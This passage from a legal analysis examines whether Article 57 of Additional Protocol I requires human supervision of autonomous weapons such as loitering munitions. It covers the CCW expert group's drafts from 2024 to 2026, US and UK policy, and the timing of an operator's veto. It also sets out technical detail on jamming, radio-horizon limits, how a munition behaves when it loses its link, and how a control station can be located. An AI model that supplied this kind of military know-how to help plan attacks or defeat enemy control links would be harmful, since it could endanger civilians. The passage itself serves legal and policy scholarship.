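Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because a few people can use many of them. If every munition needs its own operator, a force that can staff four consoles can launch only four munitions at a time. A government could object to supervision as a precaution on this ground, but no government statement to that effect could be found.

A shortage of staff can excuse an attacker, but less easily if the commander who controls the resources decides what is feasible, as the United States suggests. A commander who left three trained operators idle cannot truthfully say that nobody else was available to watch, even if a soldier with one console could.

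The number of operators needed also depends on timing. Suppose a force launches 40 munitions, each dives once at a random moment during an hour, and an operator has to watch only the last 50 seconds before impact. An average of about 0.56 munitions (40 × 50 ÷ 3,600) will be diving at any moment. Four operators could cover nearly all the dives if the system alerted them in time. If all 40 munitions dived together to overwhelm the enemy's defences, four operators could watch only a tenth of them.

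This calculation overstates how well operators can supervise, because an operator who first sees a target 50 seconds before impact lacks the continuous awareness that the ICRC considers necessary and may not recognise what is on the screen. It still shows that the objection is much stronger for a mass attack than for munitions searching independently. Even in a mass attack, the commander could assign the available operators to the munitions closest to civilians.

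Automation can also reduce the burden of supervision. In 2018 the United States argued that automation frees operators from basic tasks and gives them more time to understand the wider situation. A force that accepts this argument cannot easily claim that it has too many autonomous weapons for anyone to watch, at least until it has considered whether software could flag doubtful cases for an operator.

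Nominal supervision would not answer the objection. Palestine uses the term "nominal human input" for an act, such as a mindless click, that adds no wider information to the decision to strike. It introduced the term to stop manufacturers from avoiding the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the same test is useful for precautions. If one operator must watch so many screens that the attacks would proceed as if nobody were there, the operator protects nobody, and the attacker has no reason under Article 57 to provide one.

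### Who judges feasibility

The United States holds that no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment suits every context. Britain similarly says that the type and timing of human involvement should depend on the weapon, its purpose and the environment. The six states' draft articles leave the assessment of precautions to commanders and planners. On this view, lawyers should not decide in advance that every munition needs a supervisor.

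The conditional argument is consistent with this, because whether it requires supervision depends on the circumstances of each attack. It would conflict with command discretion only if a commander's decision could never be judged wrong, which the draft articles do not claim. They say that commanders "need to assess" which precautions are feasible, so a commander who never considered supervision would fail to meet even this requirement. They also require good faith and due diligence in relying on autonomous functions, and provide for investigations and discipline.

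According to the draft articles, whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is likely to perform, what alternatives are consistent with customary military practice, and how urgent the attack is. In the case of the radar beside the flats, the seeker cannot detect the flats, a working video link is an alternative, and the operator has time to look because the radar threatens nobody for the next hour. A commander who still left the operator out would need some other reason, such as danger to the crew.

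The US standard of care is less demanding. The United States would assess the duties that protect civilians in light of the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. A commander who does not supervise loitering munitions will look careless if most armed forces supervise theirs, but may meet the standard if most stop doing so. A test based on practice is therefore a weak protection when the technology is changing the practice.

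Commanders may not want unlimited discretion. In March 2026 Belgium told the expert group that commanders "need a clear framework" because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Belgium also said that commanders demand predictable and controllable effects, which an attacker might achieve with a supervisor or with strict limits set before launch.

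### Control before activation

In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that sensors and computers let personnel set when, where and how a weapon uses force without manually controlling it at all times. Russia likewise says that the person who plans the operation should decide how to use the weapon. It counts both prompt intervention and limits on targets, time and area as ways to exercise control.

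Such limits may leave an operator with no harm to prevent in a particular attack. A government could go further and argue that control before activation is always enough, whatever an operator might see later. Unlike the objections about speed, jamming and staffing, this argument would reject the conditional argument entirely, because it would excuse the attacker from supervising the attack even when the communications link works and an operator is available.

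The word "all" in "all feasible precautions" counts against this position. An attacker who has carefully chosen the search area has taken one precaution, but still has to consider others that would reduce the remaining harm. The United States reasoned this way in 2019 when it recommended further precautions, including monitoring, even for attacks that already satisfied the proportionality rule. Limits set in advance also do not change if the radar truck later parks beside the flats.

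In September 2026, hours before the expert group was due to adopt its final report, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon "at every phase of its use". This wording comes from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The delegate asked for the statement to appear in writing on the convention's website, and the chair agreed.

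The conditional argument is consistent with this understanding. An operator who looks at the video only after the munition has found a radar does not exercise constant control, and being able to abort the attack is different from steering the weapon. Nobody needs to watch while the munition crosses an empty sea. A government could agree with Türkiye on these points and still hold that Article 57 requires someone to watch the last two minutes of an attack near a town.

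Türkiye has a wider understanding of paragraph 36(d), one of the provisions on human judgment and control. It said the paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". If striking a radar counts as such a function, Türkiye could argue that prior authorisation is enough under the text. But permission to use an autonomous function does not settle which precautions the user must take with it.

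To avoid taking on new legal duties, Türkiye also said that the word "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that accepting this wording did not mean recognising it as settled customary law. This statement limits what others can infer from Türkiye's support for the report, but it is not a rejection of the customary duty to take feasible precautions.

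### Buying a weapon without a link

Suppose a state orders loitering munitions without a radio link, although the manufacturer offers one. Two years later, a commander who has no other suitable weapon uses one to attack the radar, and it kills people in the flats. The state says that supervision was impossible, but this was only because it had chosen to buy munitions without the link.

One answer is that the plea succeeds, because the commander could not install a radio that night and Article 57 does not address procurement officials in peacetime. Quéguiner's view that states need not buy the most precise weapons seems to apply to radio links too. A contrary rule could favour rich armed forces, which can afford secure links, and might require courts to decide what a defence ministry should have bought. Britain's declaration also supports this answer, because it limits the duty to cancel an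 attack to people who have the practical possibility of doing so.

The opposing answer is that a state may not make supervision impossible and then rely on that impossibility. McFarland's principle that people must keep the means of performing their duties supports this answer, as does the rule in the general law of state responsibility that a state cannot plead force majeure for a situation its own conduct brought about. The analogy is imperfect because force majeure excuses the breach of a duty, whereas feasibility determines what the duty requires. If supervision was not feasible, there may have been no breach to excuse.

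The draft articles give some support to the second answer. Under them, measures during development should include considering precautions and features that reduce the risk to civilians, among them features that "otherwise enhance control". The United States also wants legal reviewers to advise those who develop or acquire a weapon to consider ways of making civilian harm less likely. But a state that considered a radio link and rejected it because of cost, weight or the danger of hacking would have complied with both texts.

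The draft articles also contain a limit that favours the first answer. They list, as a possible precaution, choosing other munitions that reduce the danger to civilians "while offering the same or superior military advantage". If the linked munition carries a smaller warhead or is easier to detect, its owner could argue that the provision does not cover it. Monitoring is a separate item without this limit, so the limit matters more when the attacker is choosing between weapons than when it is deciding whether to use a link already on board.

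Neither answer works for every purchase. If the force also has linked munitions within reach, the defence fails on the ICRC's reasoning because the attacker could have used one of them. If a commander has the radios removed shortly before an attack, Article 57 applies directly because the removal is part of planning the attack. A poor state that could afford only the simpler munition has the best claim to the defence.

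The difficult case is when a state could easily have bought a communications link but did not, and the commander has no other munition to use. The better view is that the commander does not breach Article 57 merely by failing to supervise, because the commander could not have made supervision possible. The commander must still compensate by choosing a smaller area, a shorter search or a different time of day, and must comply with the other rules on attacks. Article 57 gives a court little basis for condemning the purchase itself, unless evidence shows that the state left out the link to escape the duty to supervise.

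## Negotiated texts on human control and deactivation

Article 57 hardly restricts the purchase of weapons that nobody can stop, but states could agree separately on what such weapons must be able to do. The CCW expert group worked on a text of this kind from 2024 to 2026. Its drafts called for human control and a way to switch the weapons off, but the December 2025 version allowed a self-destruct mechanism in place of an operator.

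### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, but do not mention supervision or deactivation. The group's 2019 report went a little further. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegation said in September 2026 that the report included the idea that IHL could require intervention in a weapon's operation where feasible.

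In 2023 the group agreed that compliance with IHL needs "control" over these weapons, without specifying that the control must be human. The United States later pointed out that the group had never agreed on the term "human control".

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then began the rolling text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the November 2024 version, which described human control and judgment as essential. By 2025 the usual phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden and Belgium had wanted "meaningful human control" and regarded this phrase as a compromise.

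The May 2025 version had the phrase in Box II, which covers existing IHL. In December the chair moved it to Box III, explaining that this box covers obligations specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The move makes it harder to cite the phrase as restating what Article 57 already requires.

### The deactivation clause of December 2025

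Box III, paragraph 7D, of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) asks states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. (GGE on LAWS is the expert group's official abbreviation.)

The words "and/or" let a state choose an off switch, an automatic mechanism or both. The ICRC's treaty proposals allow self-destruction only where supervision is not feasible. Paragraph 7D has no such condition, so a state could leave out a radio link it could easily have fitted. The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation, so the clause sets no deadline for self-destruction, although paragraph 7B recommends limits on how long a weapon operates.

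Paragraph 7D does not require anyone to watch the weapon. Suppose three munitions are launched at the radar beside the flats. The first has an abort link and an operator watching the video, the second has the same link but no one at the console, and the third has no link and destroys itself after an hour. All three satisfy the clause, but only the first has an operator who might notice the people in the flats. The ICRC similarly explained that "can" in a later draft requires users to be able to take a measure, not necessarily to take it.

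The clause is also only a recommendation, because paragraph 7 begins "States should ensure". By contrast, paragraph 5 allows autonomous weapons to be used "only" in accordance with IHL, including the rules on precautions. Paragraph 8 adds that states "must" take the listed measures into account in design, development and use. A state would therefore have to consider an off switch but could decide against one. If Article 57 required supervision in a particular attack, paragraph 5 would cover that duty, and compliance with paragraph 7D would not excuse a breach.

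### Whether "context-appropriate" control requires a supervisor

The December text lists ways to ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control but does not define the term. A human must assess the legal obligations, and those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and a commander can arrange all of this before launch.

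This leaves room for unsupervised operation. The text characterises these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", so requiring intervention in every strike would fit poorly with its own definition. But "context-appropriate" is not a general permission to leave the operator out. If civilians may enter the search area, limits set an hour earlier may no longer control the effects, and appropriate control may then include someone who can stop the attack.

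States still disagreed about the phrase "context-appropriate" in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). By the September 2026 session, the chair's text no longer contained it. A separate paragraph instead listed factors relevant to control, including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

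### Judgment and control in September 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June 2026 and a draft final report of 7 July. The measures appeared in paragraph 36(a) to (d) of the July draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Norway said this draft made clear that human judgment and control did not mean constant direct human control.

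Before the last session, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, he told the group that putting "human" before "control" had caused ambiguity for some delegations. The change also made it easier to argue that a machine may exercise the control. Portugal and Pakistan objected for this reason, while Finland said that a weapon's onboard systems could abort an attack after a human no longer could.

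His new paragraph 36 allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Ireland feared that one determination before activation would replace human judgment indefinitely. It proposed requiring humans to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon operates. Ireland insisted that this did not mean constant direct control, but Singapore and Finland thought it was close to that.

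Norway supported a version of the Irish proposal and relied on Article 57. It argued that a determination before activation is sometimes but not always enough, because the duty of constant care "requires reassessment as circumstances change". In its reading, humans must be able to act on a judgment whenever the law requires one. An attacker might therefore have to keep a link to a munition while it searches near a town.

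### Rival versions of the power to stop

By then the deactivation clause was paragraph 38(d) in the chair's proposals. Delegates described it as requiring users to be able to deactivate or neutralise weapons in a timely manner. The United Arab Emirates called the clause an important operational guarantee, and Sri Lanka, Ecuador and Italy also defended it. The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL does not set abstract time limits on a weapon's operation.

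The United States proposed two clauses in its place. The first, modelled on the 1996 mines protocol, concerned neutralising or deactivating a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. The second covered ways to redirect, suspend or cancel a strike, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, where feasible and "necessary under these rules". It was meant to address Ireland's concern about long gaps between human judgment and the use of force.

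The table compares these versions by asking whether a munition without a link, which destroys itself after an hour, would satisfy them.

| Version | What it calls for | Would the unsupervised munition satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Yes |
| Paragraph 38(d), as delegates described it | Ability to deactivate or neutralise in a timely manner | Perhaps, if automatic neutralisation counts and an hour is timely |
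| China's proposal | Appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities, included during development "as needed" | Yes, if the state sees no need for more |
| US clause on weapons that have served their purpose | Neutralisation or deactivation, where feasible | Yes, if the weapon's purpose lasts the full hour |
| US clause on intervention | Power to redirect, suspend or cancel, or monitoring and intervention, where feasible and necessary under IHL | Only if intervention is not feasible or IHL does not call for it |
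| Ireland's proposal | Capacity to act on human judgment throughout operation | No on Finland's reading, sometimes on Norway's |

The US clause on intervention closely resembles the conditional argument. It makes the power to stop an attack depend on feasibility and on what the rules on attacks require, and it mentions monitoring as well as deactivation. The United States distinguished intervention from three measures it considered always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It said intervention is "at times not feasible", which the conditional argument allows for.

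Much of the dispute was over whether the whole list of measures was compulsory. Ireland, Belgium, Egypt and the ICRC opposed treating it as optional. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea saw the measures as tools or examples whose use depends on the circumstances. The chair avoided verbs such as "must" and "should" and wrote that measures "include inter alia" those listed. Norway praised this wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Bangladesh thought it risked turning essential safeguards into options.

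### The final report

On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft without the former paragraph 34, on manufacturing and related matters. This made the paragraph on control and human judgment 35 and the one on measures 37. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had deleted the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked watering down existing obligations.

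The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus in a session that ran from 4 September into the early hours of 5 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch describes the report as requiring control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", with measures for exercising them. Neither his presentation nor Human Rights Watch's summary quotes the deactivation clause. Anyone relying on that clause should check the final report, because delegations were changing the text until the last evening.

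Hours before adoption, Türkiye named paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples of those that use "must", according to the United Nations transcript. It did not name paragraph 36, which by then contained the measure on mission parameters, in 36(d). Türkiye's list was not exhaustive, but the omission fits the chair's decision to avoid verbs such as "must" in that measure.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes that weakened the text. Removing the reference to design and development matters most for supervision, because an operator can stop a munition only if someone has built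 in the means. The December text would at least have made states consider those means when designing a weapon.

The chair had also proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously. Türkiye, Italy, Denmark and South Korea welcomed this, while Portugal, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted to keep the limit. Norway noted that a human can use such a limit to require new authorisation after a set number of strikes. This gives a human another chance to assess the situation, even without continuous monitoring. An earlier provision confining autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects had been removed before the session.

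### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group could only recommend next steps. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, the committee chair, drafted a mandate calling for a "draft protocol" by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The conference needed consensus and, after Russian objections, adopted a weaker mandate shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The adopted text is a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. ABC News'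 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. The expert group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

### What the texts can show about Article 57

Agreement among a treaty's parties about its meaning can guide interpretation, but the expert group's report is poor evidence of such agreement on Article 57. The group works under the CCW, to which many parties to Additional Protocol I do not belong, and its consensus included the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye, which are not parties to the protocol. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said the group was not codifying or developing international law.

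The drafting record is more useful as evidence of individual governments' views. Norway, a party to Additional Protocol I, has said that constant care can require reassessment after activation. The United States has proposed that attackers monitor and intervene where this is feasible and necessary under the rules on attacks, which is relevant to the customary duty of precaution. Both statements support the conditional argument, but the US proposal deserves somewhat less weight because a delegation may offer wording mainly to avoid a stricter text.

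The negotiating record weighs more heavily against the general requirement of human judgment, at least if that means a human decision during every attack. Ireland, Switzerland and the ICRC all wanted strong text but accepted that control need not be constant or direct. Sri Lanka was unusual in calling for real-time control.

The deletions are weaker evidence on whether Article 57 already requires operators to be able to stop attacks. A government might argue that states would have kept the stronger wording if it did. But several opponents objected to making measures compulsory in all circumstances, and a state can object to that while accepting that a measure is sometimes required. The chair's removal of paragraph 34 also shows that drafters may drop a provision because weaker wording could damage existing law.

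## What deployed weapons show about practicability

According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines as the obvious exception. A government that claims supervision is generally impracticable therefore has to explain why armed forces already do it routinely.

Conditions usually favour supervision, though. According to the ICRC, many of these weapons do not move, and most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. In 2019 the ICRC noted that armed forces also tend to switch on the autonomous mode for limited periods. A sailor supervising a gun on the same ship has a much easier job than someone supervising a munition 80 kilometres behind enemy lines, so experience with ships' guns is weak evidence about loitering munitions.

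### Guns, vehicle defences and loitering munitions

A close-in gun such as the American Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar picks up an approaching object, its computer works out whether the object threatens the ship, and in automatic mode the gun opens fire unless someone stops it. A sailor watches from a console and can hold fire or take the gun out of automatic mode. A cable connects the console to the gun, so the enemy cannot jam the command, and if the console fails the crew can cut the power.

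An active protection system does a similar job for a tank. Sensors detect an incoming rocket, a computer predicts whether it will hit, and a launcher fires an interceptor at it close to the vehicle. Fragments can injure people on foot nearby. The crew decides when to arm and disarm the system. The ICRC says that both close-in guns and active protection systems let the user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, but for a tank this can hardly mean stopping an interceptor once a rocket is in the air.

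The operator of a loitering munition such as the Mini Harpy depends on a radio link to receive video and send commands. If a munition has no abort function, its user depends on limits set before launch. Shelby Smith, whom Jensen quotes, suggests that limits on range may give some control over loitering munitions without monitoring, though they would not protect a block of flats inside the permitted area.

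One version of the Harpy can fly for nine hours, which is longer than a normal working shift, so supervising it continuously would take at least two operators in turn. Most forces could probably arrange this for one munition but would find it harder for twenty.

### The time budget

An operator can veto a strike only if the time available is longer than the time needed. The time available is the weapon's remaining distance to the target divided by its speed of approach. The time needed is the link delay plus the time it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and act.

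Suppose the link delay is 1 second, and the operator takes 5 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 1 to act. The operator then needs 12 seconds in total.

| Case | Distance | Speed | Time available | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 15 km | 300 m/s | 50 s | 38 s |
| Faster missile approaching a ship | 15 km | 900 m/s | 17 s | 5 s |
| Rocket fired at a vehicle | 60 m | 300 m/s | 0.2 s | None |
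| Mini Harpy, flats visible late | 1 km | 100 m/s | 10 s | None |
| Mini Harpy, flats visible early | 5 km | 100 m/s | 50 s | 38 s |

The figures for the ship overstate the time available, because the gun has to fire before the missile arrives. If it must open fire when the faster missile is 1.5 kilometres away, the operator has 15 seconds, with only 3 to spare. Several missiles arriving together would use up that margin. For the rocket, 0.2 seconds is about how long a person takes to press a button when an expected light comes on, leaving no time to decide whether to press it.

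The same arithmetic applies to a loitering munition. If it flies at 100 metres a second and its operator needs 12 seconds, its camera must show the flats from at least 1.2 kilometres away. Each further second of link delay adds 100 metres. A better camera can therefore make supervision practicable in an attack where it otherwise would not be.

The operator usually has much longer to switch the whole system off than to veto a single interceptor, as with the ship's crew that sees an airliner coming. If a tank drives at 10 metres a second towards a crowded market that its crew can see from 600 metres away, the crew has 60 seconds to disarm the active protection system, 300 times as long as it would have for a veto. Disarming the system leaves the tank exposed, which may be too much to ask if enemy soldiers with rockets are waiting in the market. The crew would give up less protection if it could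 block interceptors on one side only.

Recalling a loitering munition during its search is equivalent to disarming it. If the munition searches for half an hour before a 20-second dive, the operator has that half hour to learn that civilians have entered the area and recall it, provided the communications link works.

### How radio links fail

Jamming overwhelms a signal with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, which favours a jammer near the target. If the control station is 40 kilometres from the munition and a jammer of equal power is 4 kilometres from it, the jamming reaches the munition 100 times as strong as the operator's commands. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can reduce some of the jammer's advantage.

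A jammer near the target may disrupt the video much less than the operator's commands, because the video receiver is at the control station, far from the jammer. The operator may then see the flats clearly but have no way to stop the dive. A working video feed is therefore not enough to show that supervision was feasible under Article 57.

Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block a link. Over smooth ground, the longest direct radio path in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. An operator with a 10-metre mast can reach a munition about 140 kilometres away if it is flying at 1,000 metres. If the target is 80 kilometres away, the link fails once the munition drops below about 265 metres.

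Losing the link matters more when the dive is shallow. A munition diving vertically at 100 metres a second covers the last 265 metres of altitude in less than three seconds, which leaves the operator little time to act anyway. At the same speed, a munition descending at 10 degrees takes about 15 seconds, so the operator would have to notice the flats and send the command before the link is lost. A relay aircraft or a satellite could keep the link open, if the attacker has one available.

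Transmitting also exposes the people who do it to artillery fire. The enemy can locate a station by measuring the direction of its signal from two receivers and finding where the two lines cross.

### What a weapon does without its link

Engineers can program a munition to respond to a lost link in several ways.

| Setting | Effect on civilians near the target | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
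| Continue | The strike goes ahead with no chance of a veto | None immediately |
| Return | No strike | The attack, and possibly the position of the launch site |
| Hold, circling until the link returns | No strike in the meantime | Flying time and exposure to air defences |
| Self-destruct | No strike, but debris falls below the munition | The munition |

Every setting except "continue" lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming the munition. This is a serious military objection, and the enemy would have a reason to put jammers beside its most valuable targets. But if the software allows it, the attacker can use different settings during one flight. The munition could be set to continue if jammed over empty desert and to hold if jammed within two kilometres of a town.

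The "hold" setting can reduce the number of proper strikes lost when attacks require supervision. In the invented example above, the link worked in 30 percent of attacks. A munition that broke off whenever the link failed caused 1.4 expected civilian casualties per 100 attacks and lost 68.6 proper strikes. If the munition instead circles and the link returns in half of the jammed attacks, the operator supervises 65 attacks out of 100. Expected casualties rise to 3.1 because more attacks go ahead, but the number of proper strikes lost falls to 36.7. Continuing unsupervised would have caused 9.8 expected casualties.

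These settings conflict with keeping the control station silent until it has to send an abort command. A munition can detect a lost link only when an expected signal fails to arrive, so the station has to transmit regularly to keep the munition from returning or circling. If the station sends a short signal once a minute, a munition flying at 100 metres a second may travel 6 kilometres before it detects the loss. More frequent signals shorten that distance but make the crew easier to find.

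### Terminal guidance and optical fibre in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides jam radio so heavily that pilots of small attack drones often lose the link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. One response has been terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units were using by 2025. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and software then steers the drone into that vehicle even if the link fails.

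The drone guides itself to the target, but a person has still selected that target, so the drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), similarly calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it homes in on individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that strikes the truck its pilot marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that loses its link and looks for any truck in the area is autonomous.

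Mistakes can blur the distinction between guiding a drone to a chosen target and selecting the target. If smoke hides the marked truck and the software picks up a different one, the drone hits something nobody chose, although its designers never meant it to select targets. Public accounts of terminal guidance are good evidence that jamming encouraged its use. However, they come largely from manufacturers and from units that publicise their successes, so they don't reliably show how often such mistakes happen.

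Terminal guidance removes the pilot's veto at the end of the flight. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies on for 20 seconds with nobody able to stop it, so the pilot's last view of the target is 20 seconds old at impact. Someone who launches an unsupervised loitering munition may be relying on hour-old information about a target that nobody has seen. Where jamming prevents a pilot from supervising the whole flight, having the pilot choose the target shortly before impact may therefore be the best precaution available.

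The other response to jamming, the fibre-optic drone, keeps the operator's veto. The drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries video and commands. Jammers cannot interrupt these signals, and the pilot does not reveal a position by transmitting. Russian forces introduced these drones on a large scale in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and the cable's length limits the drone's range, commonly to 10 to 20 kilometres, though some spools hold more.

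Fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable, weaken the argument that jamming makes supervision impossible, but only at short range. If a unit has one ready and the target is a radar 12 kilometres away beside a block of flats, the unit has to consider using the drone before it sends an autonomous munition that nobody can stop. If the radar is 80 kilometres away, or the attacker still has to find it in a large area, a fibre-optic drone cannot replace a loitering munition such as the Mini Harpy.

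### The Pentagon's rules on supervision

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an operator to supervise every one. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that this phrase has not changed since 2012, when he led the working group that drafted the original directive.

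The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. A close-in gun or an active protection system can qualify because the definition does not require the operator to be able to stop the first wrong shot. This standard is less demanding than the duty to minimise civilian harm, since a commander may consider avoidable damage acceptable.

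The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it before the armed forces field it. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against equipment such as missiles. A loitering munition that hunts radars needs approval even if an operator supervises it, because it is used to attack rather than defend. The officials may also approve an unsupervised one. Among other things, they must check that its design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets.

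According to Scharre, operators were expected under the old directive to be beside a supervised defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 directive allows the operator to be elsewhere, and allows a supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval. This protects the operator, but stopping the weapon from a distance depends on the network. The weapon still counts as supervised even though jamming could prevent the operator from stopping it.

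The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 version of the directive has no such clause. The omission makes little difference for semi-autonomous weapons, because a drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so falls under the rules for autonomous weapons.

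The 2023 directive does not prescribe what a weapon that is already autonomous should do when it loses its link to the operator. Designers have to plan for that loss, because the directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires tests against realistic countermeasures. But the weapon has to break off or seek an operator's input only if it cannot keep within its commander's limits, which since 2023 have covered area and other conditions as well as time. Suppose jamming cuts the link to a munition 20 minutes into a permitted hour, and the munition then finds the radar beside the flats. It is still within its limits of time and area, so the directive would let it attack unless the commander had made a working link one of the conditions.

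These rules may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for more modest changes to the definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 rules should check whether the Pentagon has replaced them.

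The directive's text also shows little about what American operators do in practice. The Pentagon has been largely unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Britain's approach

In a 2019 statement to the CCW expert group, which Jensen quotes, Britain took a broader position. It said that human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" during a weapon's development and use, and warned against concentrating on a single function or stage. This is a diplomatic statement of policy and less detailed than the American directive, but it bears more directly on Article 57 because Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I and the United States is not.

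Under this approach, thorough testing or a small search area can partly replace a supervisor. But factory tests of a seeker cannot establish whether a radar will be beside a block of flats when the weapon attacks it. Britain also wants control to suit the operational context, which near a town could include supervision during the flight.

### Why common practice does not prove a duty

If most navies keep a sailor at the console of a close-in gun, a captain who leaves the console empty cannot easily argue that staffing it was impracticable. Practice supports this inference only where conditions are similar, so the naval example would be weak evidence against a commander whose munition was 80 kilometres away with its communications jammed.

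A legal duty is harder to establish, because custom depends on a belief that the law requires the practice, and armed forces have other reasons to supervise their weapons. A sailor watches the gun partly so that it does not shoot down the ship's own helicopter. Gallego's first question in his letter is about friendly fire, and he also warns that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident. The American directive is an internal policy that a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite in three months, so it is poor evidence that the government considers each of its rules a legal obligation.

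If armed forces began to deploy loitering munitions without operators, that would not prove that supervision had become impracticable, because they might be doing so to reduce staffing.

However, the conditional argument does not need a separate customary duty to supervise. Article 57 already requires feasible precautions, and practice helps show which precautions are feasible. Practice cannot show that an operator would spare civilians, which is the argument's other condition. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though human crews were operating the batteries.

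## Accidents and experiments on how well supervisors intervene

Article 57 requires a precaution because of the civilian harm the attacker can expect it to prevent. A supervisor who rarely notices a weapon's mistakes prevents little harm, so the case for requiring supervision depends partly on how well people intervene. In the hypothetical example above, a supervisor who caught 60 percent of wrongful strikes spared 7.2 civilians per 100 attacks. One who caught 10 percent would spare 1.2, and might still abort just as many proper strikes by mistake.

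Much of the evidence comes from air defence, where crews have worked with highly automated weapons for decades and official inquiries have examined the failures. Most of these failures involved friendly military aircraft, not civilians. But the crews, like a supervisor under Article 57, had to notice that the machine had the wrong target and prevent or stop the attack in time.

### The Tornado

The Patriot is an American air defence missile system with two modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

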